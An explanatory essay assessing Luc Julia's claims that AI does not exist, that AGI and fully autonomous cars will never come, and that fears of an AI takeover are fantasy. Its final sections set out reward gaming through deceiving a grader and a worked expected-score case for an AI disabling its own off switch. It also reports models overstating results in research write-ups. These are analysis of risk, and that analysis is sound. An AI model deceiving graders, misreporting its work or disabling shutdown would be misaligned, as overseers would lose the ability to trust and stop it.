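# Luc Julia, Thinkerview and the claim that "artificial intelligence does not exist"

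## Who is Luc Julia, and what was the Thinkerview interview?

Luc Julia (born 1966) is a French-American engineer who specialises in human-computer interaction, the design of how people and machines exchange information. He has worked for research laboratories and large technology companies in California and France, and is best known as a co-creator of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Since 2019 he has been one of France's best-known sceptics about artificial intelligence. His book *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist", 2019) treats AI as a set of specialised tools. In the book and in many interviews, including one on the French online channel Thinkerview, he argues that the fear of machines taking power is a fantasy and that there will be no artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people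 can do.

Much of Julia's standing as a sceptic comes from the credit he receives for helping to create Siri. Having worked on the first voice assistant with a mass audience, he seems well placed to tell the public what such systems are. Accounts of his biography differ most on his role in Siri, and French critics attacked his CV in 2025.

### Paris, SRI and the companies

Julia started with electronics as a child and moved to computers at about 15. In Welcome to the Jungle's *The One Who Co-created Siri* (2020), he recalls that personal computers then came only with BASIC, a simple language for beginners, and that he programmed in assembly language, which is closer to the instructions a processor executes. He took degrees in mathematics and computer science at the Université Pierre et Marie Curie in Paris, then a doctorate in computer science at the engineering school now called Télécom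 Paris. Champions Speakers, a speakers' agency that lists him, dates the doctorate to 1995. His research in those years was on gesture recognition and multimodal interfaces, which let a person combine inputs such as speech and pointing in one request.

He began his American career in 1994 at SRI International, a non-profit research institute in California, according to Télécom Paris' *Luc Julia, world-renowned expert in artificial intelligence, joins Groupe Renault (Automobilsport)* (2021). According to Champions Speakers, he joined SRI's speech laboratory in 1996 as a research engineer specialising in web interfaces and created the Computer Human Interaction Center at SRI in 1998. Motivational Speakers Agency's *Luc Julia* credits him and his team there with the first smart car, though whether it was the first depends heavily on what counts as smart.

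SRI's speech research also gave rise to Nuance Communications, which became a leading speech-recognition company. Télécom Paris says Julia "participated in the launch". IEN Europe's *Artificial Intelligence is a Fantasy*, an interview for an industrial trade magazine, describes him as Nuance's co-creator and a former researcher at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Télécom Paris' more modest wording is safer. Accounts of his role in Siri show the same shift from participant to creator.

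After SRI he moved into business. The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* lists ORB Networks, a start-up that the chip company Qualcomm later bought, followed by a post as chief technologist at Hewlett-Packard, Siri at Apple, and then Samsung. Ingeniøren's *Luc Julia*, a speaker profile from the Danish engineering weekly, describes him as Samsung's chief technology officer and vice-president for innovation from 2012 to 2017, working on the "internet of things" (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection). He then helped develop Samsung's AI laboratory in Paris. He was still a senior vice-president at the company in December 2020, when Welcome to the Jungle published its interview.

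In April 2021 he joined the carmaker Renault, where he became chief scientific officer. It is less certain whether he still holds the post. The last firm date for it is February 2025, when the Luxembourg magazine Delano published an interview with him, *There's no point in developing these big 'things' like OpenAI* (2025). Two later or earlier biographies, both undated, differ on his current role. London Speaker Bureau's *Luc Julia* gives Renault as his current employer, while Speak Out UK's *Luc Julia* introduces him as co-founder of an organisation called ODIA and a former Apple director. The Speak Out UK page may well be the newer one, because agencies often leave old biographies online.

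### Who made Siri

A voice assistant turns speech into text, works out what the speaker wants, passes the request to a service that can meet it, such as a calendar or a restaurant guide, and then speaks or displays the answer. The work that led to Apple's version took more than a decade, first at SRI, then at a start-up called Siri Inc. and finally at Apple. Julia's biographers often use "Siri" for all of this work, and many of their disagreements stem from this.

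In the 1990s, Julia worked at SRI with Adam Cheyer, a computer scientist who later co-founded Siri Inc. According to Maddyness, a French news site about start-ups, Julia created in 1997, "within his own laboratory", the patents that became Siri ten years later. That date does not fit well with Champions Speakers' chronology, in which he was a research engineer in the speech laboratory that year and his own center opened only in 1998. Champions Speakers also describes him as "responsible for" Siri's core patents, while another agency, Motivational Speakers Agency, describes him as a co-author of them. Shared authorship fits better with his work alongside Cheyer in that period.

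Even undisputed patents would settle only part of the question, because a patent identifies the people who devised a method. Turning that method into a product that millions of people can use takes years of further design and programming, and in Siri's case a new group did much of that work.

That group formed Siri Inc. in 2007. Its founders were Cheyer; Dag Kittlaus, a former telecoms executive who ran the company; and Tom Gruber, a computer scientist who specialised in representing knowledge in forms software can use. Didier Guzzoni, a Swiss engineer, was a founding member and chief scientist; in 2008 he completed a doctoral thesis on a platform for building intelligent applications. Julia was not one of the founders, but two pages from the French venture-capital firm daphni give him that role or a larger one. *Luc Julia*, a podcast announcement, calls him "a co-founder of Siri alongside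 Adam Cheyer". *The Genius Behind Siri, with Luc Julia* states that Siri "was created by Luc Julia" long before it became an Apple product, and does not mention the others.

The podcast announcement also wrongly claims that Siri went from zero to 500 million users within a year. Apple released its version on 14 October 2011, at first only on the iPhone 4S, so it could not have had half a billion users twelve months later. Maddyness quotes Julia giving the same figure more plausibly, as Siri's user count at the time of a much later interview.

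Apple bought Siri Inc. in 2010, and Julia's role from then on is better established. He directed Siri at Apple according to London Speaker Bureau's biography, or its operations according to Speak Out UK's. Motivational Speakers Agency mentions a team of 85 people, apparently this one. His interview with Welcome to the Jungle covers the building of Siri's back end at Apple, the software on remote servers that handles requests sent from the phone. This was substantial engineering, because the service suddenly had to answer a very large number of iPhone owners. Julia spent roughly two years at Apple at most, since Champions Speakers dates his arrival to 2010 and he was at Samsung in 2012.

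Ingeniøren's profile and The Innovator's summary both say Julia co-created Siri "at Apple", but the assistant and the company behind it existed before Apple bought the company. AAE Speakers' *Luc Julia* goes further and credits him with developing the assistant's language-processing and machine-learning algorithms. That is a far larger technical claim than sharing in some patents or directing a team, and an agency's advertisement is weak evidence for it.

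Most of these accounts come from businesses that want to sell a talk or attract listeners, and they may well have copied from one another or from a biography that Julia's side supplied, so ten agencies repeating "co-creator" are little better evidence than one. The most useful item is a testimonial on the Speak Out UK page, signed "Adam, Co-founder of Siri", who must be Cheyer. He praises Julia as a scientist with a doctorate in user interfaces and as "a hands-on developer who can crank out code at an amazing pace". Testimonials are bound to be flattering, but Cheyer knew the work at first hand, and his words are evidence that Julia was more than a manager or a spokesman. The page gives Cheyer the title of co-founder, while its headline describes Julia as a former director of Siri at Apple, which agrees with the rest of the record.

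"Co-creator" is thus defensible in a loose sense, since Julia contributed to the early research and later ran the product at Apple. "Co-founder" is wrong, and "creator" leaves out at least four other people. Julia's experience is with narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or a small range of tasks, and above all with their user interfaces. That gives him real authority on how voice assistants work and how companies sell them. He has much less authority on whether AGI is possible, so his arguments about it need support from other sources.

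### The book of 2019

Julia was a Samsung vice-president and head of its Paris laboratory when he and the novelist Ondine Khayat wrote a 287-page book setting out his scepticism. *Luc Julia*, a profile on the French AI news site ActuIA, gives the publication date as January 2019 and the publisher as First, which also publishes the French "For Dummies" guides.

The choice of a novelist and a popular publisher suits the readers the back cover addresses: people who understand nothing about AI, people who fear that wicked robots will seize power and control the world, and people who follow new technology but want a different view of it. The blurb then traces the trouble to "an immense misunderstanding" at the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, in the United States, which gave the field its name. So the book is a popular explanation by a practitioner, and it would be unfair to expect from it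 the definitions and proofs that a technical paper or a philosophical treatise would need.

The book immediately found an audience on the radio. Colombain (2019), in *Nouveau monde. Luc Julia*, presented Julia on the public station franceinfo as one of the inventors of Siri and the book as a reply to the marketing talk around AI. The headline paired the claim that AI does not exist with a forecast that the self-driving car never will. Julia's public case therefore mixed a claim about words with predictions about machines from the beginning. He made it almost four years before the release of ChatGPT, when the AI that most French readers had encountered was a voice assistant, a translation tool or a recommendation on a shopping site.

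### Thinkerview

Julia's scepticism reached the public largely through interviews, and Thinkerview gives its guests far more time than radio does. The channel launched on YouTube at the end of 2012 and publishes long conversations, often live, with one guest or a small group. The interviewer stays off camera, and the team does not edit the recording. According to Movie Browser's catalogue entry *Thinkerview*, the channel's creator goes by "Sky", and the channel released 359 episodes between January 2013 and March 2025.

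The episodes are long, even for podcasts. Ten from the first months of 2024, listed in TheTVDB's *Season 12* (2024), and five from the start of 2026, listed in its *Season 14* (2026), ran from 80 to 213 minutes and averaged about two and a half hours. The guests in those two lists include politicians, economists, a supermarket executive, a comedian and a reggae singer. Technology is one of many subjects, along with geopolitics, finance, the media, terrorism and the environment.

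Thinkerview lists three aims on its website: to test ideas by finding their flaws and limits, to listen to points of view that get little media coverage, and to understand the complexity of present and future problems. The French journalist Marc Ullmann, quoted on the site, described it as an independent group born on the internet, unlike think tanks that answer to political parties or private interests. Volunteers run Thinkerview, and viewers fund it through donations.

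The format suits a guest with a contrarian thesis because two hours without cuts leave time to explain a slogan that sounds absurd in a headline and, if necessary, to repair a reputation. But many statements also go unchecked during the interview. The channel has tried to address this by sending viewers to CaptainFact, a site where users verify what people say in videos. It did so, for example, with Thinkerview's *Laurent Alexandre* (2017), a live interview on AI with a French physician and entrepreneur on 8 November 2017.

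No date, title, recording or transcript of Julia's own appearance on the channel has been found, so the following account of his views is based on his book and other dated interviews.

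## What does he mean by "artificial intelligence does not exist"?

Julia denies only that one kind of AI exists. "The artificial intelligence that doesn't exist is the one that works like ours," he says in Interactions' *Targeting intelligent AI regulation*, an article in a French engineering university's magazine. He does not deny that chess programs, voice assistants and chatbots exist, or that they matter. In *There Is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence*, the English edition of the book, Julia and Khayat (2019) even expect AI to have as large an effect in the long run as the steam engine or electricity.

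He has put the argument in several ways since 2019, but its steps have hardly changed:

1. The scientists who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 gave their field a misleading name, and a long misunderstanding followed.
2. What engineers have really built is a box of specialised tools, of the same family as Pascal's calculating machine.
3. Each tool beats people at its own task.
4. No tool works as human intelligence does.

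Therefore the AI of Hollywood films, a machine that thinks as people do and may turn on them, does not exist.

The conclusion follows from the fourth premise alone, if a Hollywood AI would have to work the way a human mind does. The Dartmouth story explains why people came to believe in such a machine, and the tools' superiority explains why the tools are worth having.

### The name

The Dartmouth organisers planned for ten men to spend two months on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, once someone had described it precisely enough. Julia and Khayat quote the proposal and credit the name "artificial intelligence" to one of its signatories, the computer scientist John McCarthy. They call the use of the word "intelligence" a sham because it rests on "what one wishes computers could do".

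Julia has also given other explanations for the name. In January 2019, Colombain's report on the book traced it to the need for research money. According to notes of Julia's talk in Paris on 9 December 2025, *Mythes et réalités des Intelligences Artificielles génératives* (2025), he said that "intelligence" was used in the sense of information. The proposal fits the first explanation best. Its aim was for machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, not to handle information as an intelligence service does.

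Julia and Khayat write that everyone accepted the name "artificial intelligence", but Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, disliked it and preferred "complex information processing". Julia and Khayat also describe the aim as re-creating the human brain in a machine, but the Dartmouth proposal's goal was only to build machines that could simulate what intelligence does, by whatever means. A program can meet that goal without resembling a brain.

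The name mattered to Julia for a practical reason. In the abstract of his conference talk *There is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence*, he complains of "unrealistic promises worthy of the best Hollywood films" and fears that they could lead people to abandon research. Funding for AI had already collapsed twice, in the 1970s and the late 1980s. In his book, Julia warns of a third "AI winter", which has not come.

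### The toolbox and augmented intelligence

Blaise Pascal built his calculator, the Pascaline, in 1642. It used gears to add and subtract, faster than people and without mistakes. In the December 2025 talk, Julia called it the first AI. He means the comparison to reassure people, since a calculator beats everyone at sums, yet nobody takes it for a mind or fears that it will seize power.

He treats later programs as more tools in the same box. Expert systems apply rules that people wrote by hand. Machine-learning programs extract a statistical rule from examples, which Julia and Khayat illustrate with a program that learns to tell dogs from snakes by their number of paws and whether they have scales. It will classify most new dogs and snakes correctly. Given a crocodile, which has both paws and scales, it can do little better than guess between the two, because that distinction is all it has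 learned.

Julia therefore wants "AI" to stand for "augmented intelligence". He described it to IEN Europe as a tool "that increases us" and makes tasks faster and more pleasant. The person keeps control, empathy and common sense, while the machine helps with decisions but does not make them. He often gives the example of a hammer, which can drive a nail or break a skull, depending on who holds it.

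This is attractive as a recommendation, but it describes how people use a machine, not what the machine is. The same translation program augments a translator who corrects its drafts and replaces one whose client uses the program instead. The book also contains counterexamples in which the machine decides. It describes automated decisions on bank loans as having an important impact on people's lives, and Julia writes that he would sooner trust his children to an autonomous car than let them drive.

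### Cats, Go and energy

Julia uses two numerical comparisons to support the premise that machines do not work as people do. The first is about how each learns, with Julia and Khayat saying that a machine needs something like 100,000 pictures of cats to recognise a cat with 95% accuracy, while a child needs two.

The first figure is not a general requirement. ImageNet, the picture collection behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, had at most about 1,300 training pictures per category in its main contest. Other systems used far more than 100,000. A Google network learned to detect cats from 10 million images, using 16,000 processors (Owano, 2012), but its task was harder because the images had no labels showing which ones contained cats.

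The figure of two pictures for the child is also misleading, because a toddler who meets a second cat has already spent a year or more watching objects, faces and other animals. A fair comparison would use a network already trained on other pictures, which can often learn a new category from a handful of examples. People probably still learn from less data than machines, but a ratio of 50,000 to one greatly exaggerates the gap.

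The second contrast concerns energy. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Julia told IEN Europe that such a machine needs "440kW / h", which is not a proper unit, since kilowatts measure the rate at which a machine uses energy and kilowatt-hours measure the amount. He gave a version that makes sense in a June 2023 talk, where he spoke of 2,000 computers drawing 440 kilowatts, against about 20 watts for a person, according to Video Highlight's *L’intelligence artificielle n’existe pas, par Luc Julia*, a machine-made summary.

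That comes to 220 watts per computer, which is plausible for a server, and the machine would draw 22,000 times as much power as its opponent. But the 20 watts cover only the brain, and a whole body at rest uses roughly 100. The machine's figure also soon became outdated, because in 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a stronger player that ran on a single machine with four specialised chips.

Even with better numbers, both contrasts would show only that machines get their results in a different and often more wasteful way, not that there is a limit to the results they can get.

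### Words and facts

"AI does not exist" can mean that nothing a machine does deserves to be called intelligence, which is a claim about words, or that machines can do only certain things, which is a claim about facts. Julia moves between these two claims, which need different evidence.

The Dartmouth story and the difference between programs and brains support the claim about words, as does his remark in London Speaker Bureau's *Exclusive Interview with Luc Julia, co-creator of the Apple voice assistant SIRI*, where he cites Descartes' "I think, therefore I am" and adds that AI doesn't exist "because it doesn't think". Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, also criticized the term, telling Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that it was obviously going to create hysteria.

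But something can exist even if its name is wrong. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "indivisible", and atoms exist even though physicists can split them. Whether AI exists depends largely on how it is defined. The mathematician Cédric Villani, who wrote the French government's 2018 report on AI, recalls in Regards' *L’IA rend fou* (2026) how hard he found it to define. He settled on a "pseudo-definition" of AI as any electronic technique that automates a task people would have thought reserved for humans. By that definition, AI clearly exists and covers a growing range of tasks.

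Julia's own usage also varies. In 2019 he and Khayat wrote that there was "no intelligence" in Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A few pages later they conceded that all the services available today "can be considered intelligent". According to the notes of the 2025 talk, he called Deep Blue an intelligent machine in a specific domain. If the Pascaline was the first AI, AI has existed for almost four centuries. These statements are compatible only if the slogan refers to human-like AI. ActuIA understood it that way in 2019, as a contrast between "Hollywood's Artificial Intelligence" and the real one.

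Julia's factual claim rests on the premise that machines are specialised tools, and on the book's two further statements that machines "don't invent anything new" and that they remain what human programmers have decided they should be. Anyone can test these statements. His reassurance about machines taking power depends entirely on them, because a machine that does not think in Descartes' sense might still do a great deal, including harm. His forecasts about general AI and self-driving cars therefore need evidence about what machines can do, which the argument about the name cannot provide.

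### Does "narrow tools" describe a large language model?

The toolbox was a fair description of the field in 2019. AlphaGo could not translate a sentence, and Siri, as Julia told London Speaker Bureau, gave specific answers to a range of questions its designers had selected. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, do not fit this description. Developers train them on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then usually train them further to follow instructions, and nobody lists every task they will perform. One model can translate a letter, write a computer program and summarise a contract.

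A single model can have a broad range even within one subject, such as mathematics. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced on 21 September 2026 that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of the field. Few mathematicians could follow research in all of those areas, let alone contribute to it.

Developers train a language model on a single task, predicting text, so one might argue on Julia's behalf that it is still narrow. But almost any work that people can put into writing would then count as the same task, and "narrow" would no longer exclude anything. The calculator comparison also fails for language models, because the developers of a language model discover much of what it can do by trying it, whereas Pascal knew every operation his machine would perform.

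Julia's own answer is about quality. In the December 2025 talk, he said that AIs that do everything make an enormous number of errors, and put ChatGPT's error rate that September at 40%. He said specialised systems, by contrast, reach 99% relevance because their makers feed them data they trust. Earlier that year, he had told Delano there was no point in developing "these big 'things' like OpenAI". 31C (2026), a data podcast, introduced him that August as still insisting that there are only many narrow tools, and still comparing AI to a calculator.

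Julia is right that general models make confident mistakes, and his explanation is sensible. *5 Takeaways from The AI Illusion* (El Khoury, 2026) quotes him as saying that training penalises a model for answering "I don't know", so it produces a plausible answer instead. But the 40% error rate means little by itself, because an error rate depends on the questions and the notes don't name a test.

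More importantly, Julia gives up his original premise with this answer. By complaining that AIs that do everything make too many errors, he grants that some AIs do a great many things. He has gone from saying that general tools do not exist to saying that they are not good enough, which is harder to settle because the tools keep changing.

His preferred alternative also depends on the big models. He recommends fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected data, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and passes them to a model along with the question. Either way, the specialised tool usually relies on a general language model that someone has to build first.

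### The person creates, through the prompt

After ChatGPT came out, Julia put more weight on creativity. In May 2025 he published a second book in French, *IA génératives, pas créatives* (2025), with a subtitle saying that AI "(still)" does not exist. According to the publisher's summary, generative AI systems only reproduce and regenerate existing data in response to a prompt. The English version, *The AI Illusion* (2026), followed in March 2026 with the subtitle "Why Machines Aren't Creative". One bookseller's description of it goes further, saying that AI as now constructed "can never be" creative, innovative or able to truly reason.

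The thesis is that AI output recombines what people made before, and that the credit for it belongs to the person who writes the prompt. In the 2025 talk, Julia used the Mona Lisa as an example and said that the AI generates, while the person creates through the prompt. The second claim is often reasonable for pictures, since someone who chooses the subject and style and then revises the request twenty times has contributed much of what makes the result interesting.

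The first part was already hard to defend in 2019, when Julia and Khayat wrote that AlphaGo won with methods and strategies "that were not at all human" and, ten pages later, that such programs invent nothing new.

A proof from October 2026 is a much harder test. The Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot posed in 2002, concerns systems of equations of the form

x_i − x_j = b_ij (mod p),

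where "mod p" means that one counts around a circle of p numbers. Each equation fixes one unknown as soon as the other is known, hence "unique". If some solution satisfies every equation, finding it is easy: guess one value and follow the equations from there. The conjecture says that the problem becomes extremely hard once a few equations may fail. Even if some assignment satisfies 99% of them, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard for large enough p, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that researchers believe have none.

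OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) released the results of an internal model on 6 October, including a proof of the conjecture and a computer-checked version of it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem since about 2009, began reading that evening. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote in a message that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness".

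A code here is a redundant way of writing a value, which lets a checker catch a false value by reading only a few places. Proofs of this kind use codes to turn a problem already known to be hard into a system of equations. Earlier attempts relied on two standard codes, the long code and the Hadamard code, and got stuck. After weeks of study with Khot and other experts, Moshkovitz still thought the innovation lay in the code. She named it "Hadamard with a noise test" in the abstract of a November lecture, which Aaronson (2026) reproduces in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*.

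Julia could point to that name and call the proof a recombination, because the Hadamard code and noise tests both existed before. In a sense he would be right. But human mathematicians also build new objects from old parts, and the best specialists in the world knew these parts for years without finding the combination that works. Very little human mathematics would count as creative if recombination of this quality did not.

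It is also hard to credit the person who wrote the prompt. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of its 372 results from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer point out in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the company published the prompts for only ten of them, so outsiders cannot rule out helpful hints in the rest. Still, hints seem unlikely to explain much. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, far too many for its staff to have put an original idea into each, and the prompt probably did not contain a code that struck a leading specialist as alien.

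Julia's better reply is that people did all the work surrounding the proof. Khot asked the question, generations of mathematicians wrote the work the model trained on, and engineers built the model. People also have to make the result understandable. Moshkovitz found the paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help, and experts are now preparing clearer versions. These contributions give people a large share in the achievement, but people did not come up with the new code.

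Finally, he could say that creating requires intention and understanding, and that the model had neither. That definition is defensible, but under it a machine could settle every open problem in mathematics without creating anything, so the claim would no longer be about what machines can do.

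## Was he right that general AI and an AI takeover are fantasies?

Julia has made two testable forecasts, that AGI will not come and that the fully autonomous car will never exist. He has changed the wording of both over the years. He also dismisses existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. That dismissal depends heavily on his AGI forecast.

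### What he forecast, and when

In December 2020 Julia told Welcome to the Jungle that there would be no "generic, general AI", only a bunch of separate assistants for medicine, transport and so on. He said that engineers now use only mathematics, and that an intelligence close to ours "won't be achieved through math". He did not expect quantum computers to help, because they only apply mathematics "in another dimension". He thought biology might work, since it is the closest thing to the brain, but nobody understands the brain, so building one would take a very long time.

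That left AGI possible in a distant future, but his position in 2023 sounded more absolute. In the AI Business podcast episode *Siri Co-Creator Luc Julia Debunks Misconceptions About AI*, he argued that even quantum computing cannot bring about AGI, because humanity has what the episode's description calls "a certain je ne sais quoi" that machines cannot duplicate. By March 2026 his claim was narrower again. The publisher's description of *The AI Illusion* calls AGI "scientifically impossible with current approaches", and El Khoury summarises the book's conclusion the same way, adding that more data or processing will make no difference.

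"Not with current approaches" is easier to defend than "never", but much less reassuring, because someone may find another approach. Julia himself expects new ones. According to the notes of his December 2025 talk, he foresees hybrid systems that combine the logic of the old expert systems with statistics learned from data.

His forecast about cars has a similar history. The headline of Colombain's January 2019 report was that the autonomous car would "never" exist, with no mention of what kind of car. Engineers distinguish several levels of automation, two of which matter here. A level 4 car drives itself without a human ready to take over, but only in places and conditions its operator has chosen, such as the mapped streets of one city. A level 5, or fully autonomous, car can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions a human could manage.

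In the 2023 podcast, Julia disputed Elon Musk's claim that fully autonomous driving, which seems to mean level 5, is achievable. He was milder in The Buzz Business' *Driving the future of technology*, a promotional profile from his years at Renault, where he said that AI "will not completely replace human drivers" but also imagined people working or watching a film in a self-driving car. He seems not to have softened towards Musk. AgoraVox's interview *Dr Luc Julia : "Elon Musk ment depuis 2014"*, published on 11 November 2026, takes its title from his charge that Musk has been lying since 2014, roughly when Musk began promising self-driving cars.

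Julia's account of machine learning gives a reason to doubt level 5. His dog-and-snake program fails when it is shown a crocodile, and a car that must drive everywhere will likewise keep encountering situations it wasn't trained on, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, a mattress on the motorway or a flooded lane.

### The evidence on AGI

Julia is right that quantum computing offers no special route to AGI. An ordinary computer can in principle calculate anything a quantum computer can, though sometimes far more slowly. The rest of his argument is weak. Running on mathematics limits the tasks a machine can do only if human thought contains something that no calculation can reproduce. Julia would have to say what that is, but he calls it only a "je ne sais quoi". AGI also doesn't require anyone to build a brain, and neither did the Dartmouth proposal.

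Test results are better evidence, and their rapid improvement counts against his view. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions written by specialists in many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best model scored 8%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but tools alone are unlikely to explain such a gap.

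When the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

Real work takes longer than an exam, but models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and some projects are far larger. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days.

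Good evidence also supports Julia. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text.

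Small error rates matter in jobs with many steps. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 22% of the time (0.97^50). The large software projects succeed anyway because a programming agent can run its code, see that a test fails and try again. Where nothing signals a mistake, reliability remains a serious weakness, and Julia's complaint about general systems is still reasonable.

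Open-ended research is one such area. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently devised. Two models that had not seen the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain after experiments costing thousands of dollars, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

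The contrast between these failures and the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture probably comes largely from the kind of problem. A mathematical conjecture is stated precisely, and a computer can check a proposed proof. A researcher looking for a better training method has to decide what is worth trying and judge noisy results honestly.

So AGI does not yet exist, and Julia's forecast has not failed. Other researchers were also sceptical. Fortune (2025) reported in March that more than three quarters of the researchers in one survey doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said it could come as early as 2026.

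But "fantasy" is the wrong word for something that has come this much closer in two years. To defend his 2026 version, Julia would need evidence of a limit that more data and computing cannot overcome, and models have repeatedly passed the best candidates for such a limit. The phrase "current approaches" is also somewhat vague. Developers now train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and let them use tools and work in teams. If each such change counts as a new approach, no result could refute him.

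### Driverless taxis and the level 5 car

Anyone who took the 2019 headline literally would have been badly misled. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). That is roughly what 15,000 American motorists drive in a year. Electrek, a news site on electric transport, reported that by early May 2026 Waymo was offering fully driverless rides in ten US cities, with around 400,000 paid trips a week and a target of one million by the end of the year. Chinese companies run similar services.

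All of this is level 4. Waymo chooses the cities, maps them and decides where its cars may go. No company sells a car that can drive itself on every road a person could, so Julia's forecast stands if he meant level 5. According to Electrek, Tesla had roughly 35 vehicles in Austin with safety supervisors on board and had run only one truly unsupervised taxi, in a limited part of the city, which gives Julia some support against Musk.

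The slow growth of driverless service also fits his view that clever software is not enough. Waymo has worked on driverless cars for more than 15 years, and Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice-president of onboard software, told Axios that deploying them safely at scale takes more than better AI. Thirumalai has an interest in saying so, because newer rivals could catch up more easily if better AI were enough.

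A more careful sceptic could have been right about both full autonomy and more limited services. In a discussion published by The Wall Street Journal in 2023, an expert named Rajkumar said that full autonomy may never be possible, or is at least many years or decades away, but that more limited and very useful services would come sooner. Another expert, Alexandre Bayen, doubted that driving everywhere all the time was the ultimate goal. A taxi company can make money in a city without cars that can drive everywhere, and passengers who no longer need a driver will hardly care which level of autonomy engineers assign to the car.

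Julia's own employer, Renault Group (2024), tested self-driving electric shuttles with WeRide at the French Open from 26 May to 9 June 2024, carrying spectators between a car park and the stadium. It said it planned to be a prominent player in this market, starting in Europe, and expected several thousand vehicles by 2035. Julia was then Renault's chief scientific officer, so he is unlikely to have thought all driverless transport impossible. It would have been accurate to forecast that Level 5 would not come soon. A forecast of "never" can never be confirmed, and without the restriction to Level 5 it was wrong within a few years.

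### His case against a takeover

Julia rejects the idea that AI poses an existential risk because he sees machines as tools. In his view, an AI cannot think for itself, so it has no will of its own and cannot want power, and people set its goals. Even when someone uses it to do harm, he told Interactions, "it's still a person holding the hammer handle". Defenders of this position usually add that people can switch a machine off.

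He also thinks that talk of an AI takeover is harmful, above all because it puts research at risk. In the abstract of his conference talk, he blames "a few charlatans" for making people believe that machines could one day take power "and reduce us to almost nothing".

He has a point about exaggeration. Fortune found many researchers who regard the AI companies' talk of imminent superhuman machines as marketing. But the same article notes that such predictions help to justify investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which supports research rather than choking it. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months, but the large laboratories carried on. Fear could still lead to harsh laws, but so far it has not stopped the field. Even if it did, that harm would not show that the warnings are false.

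### Bad goals without a human mind

The people who worry most about a takeover do not generally assume that a machine must think or feel as people do. The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965, and *La dernière invention ?*, by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, retells it. Suppose a machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument requires ability and a failure of control, but not consciousness, hatred or ambition.

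The failure can come from a badly specified goal. Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that score well, but the score only approximates what they want. If a program can raise its score by deceiving the grader, training can reinforce the deception, even though nobody asked for it. The claim that "people set the goals" is therefore only partly true, because people choose the score but don't directly choose the behaviour that training produces.

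The off switch does not solve this by itself. Suppose a program gets 1 point for finishing its task and 0 otherwise. It would finish with probability q if it kept running, but there is a probability p that someone switches it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is

(1 − p) × q,

and if it can disable the switch at no cost, its expected score is q, which is higher whenever p and q are above zero. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with a robot that has to fetch coffee: it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. No wish to live comes into it. The French public has heard this challenge too. In an interview with the journalist HugoDécrypte, which Stellar Moments' *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) summarises, Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, argued that "just unplug it" fails as an answer.

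This calculation does not show that real systems will behave this way. Designers can penalise any interference with the switch, and a program has to be capable enough to find and disable the switch. The disagreement with Julia is therefore about how capable the systems will become and how well developers can control what training produces.

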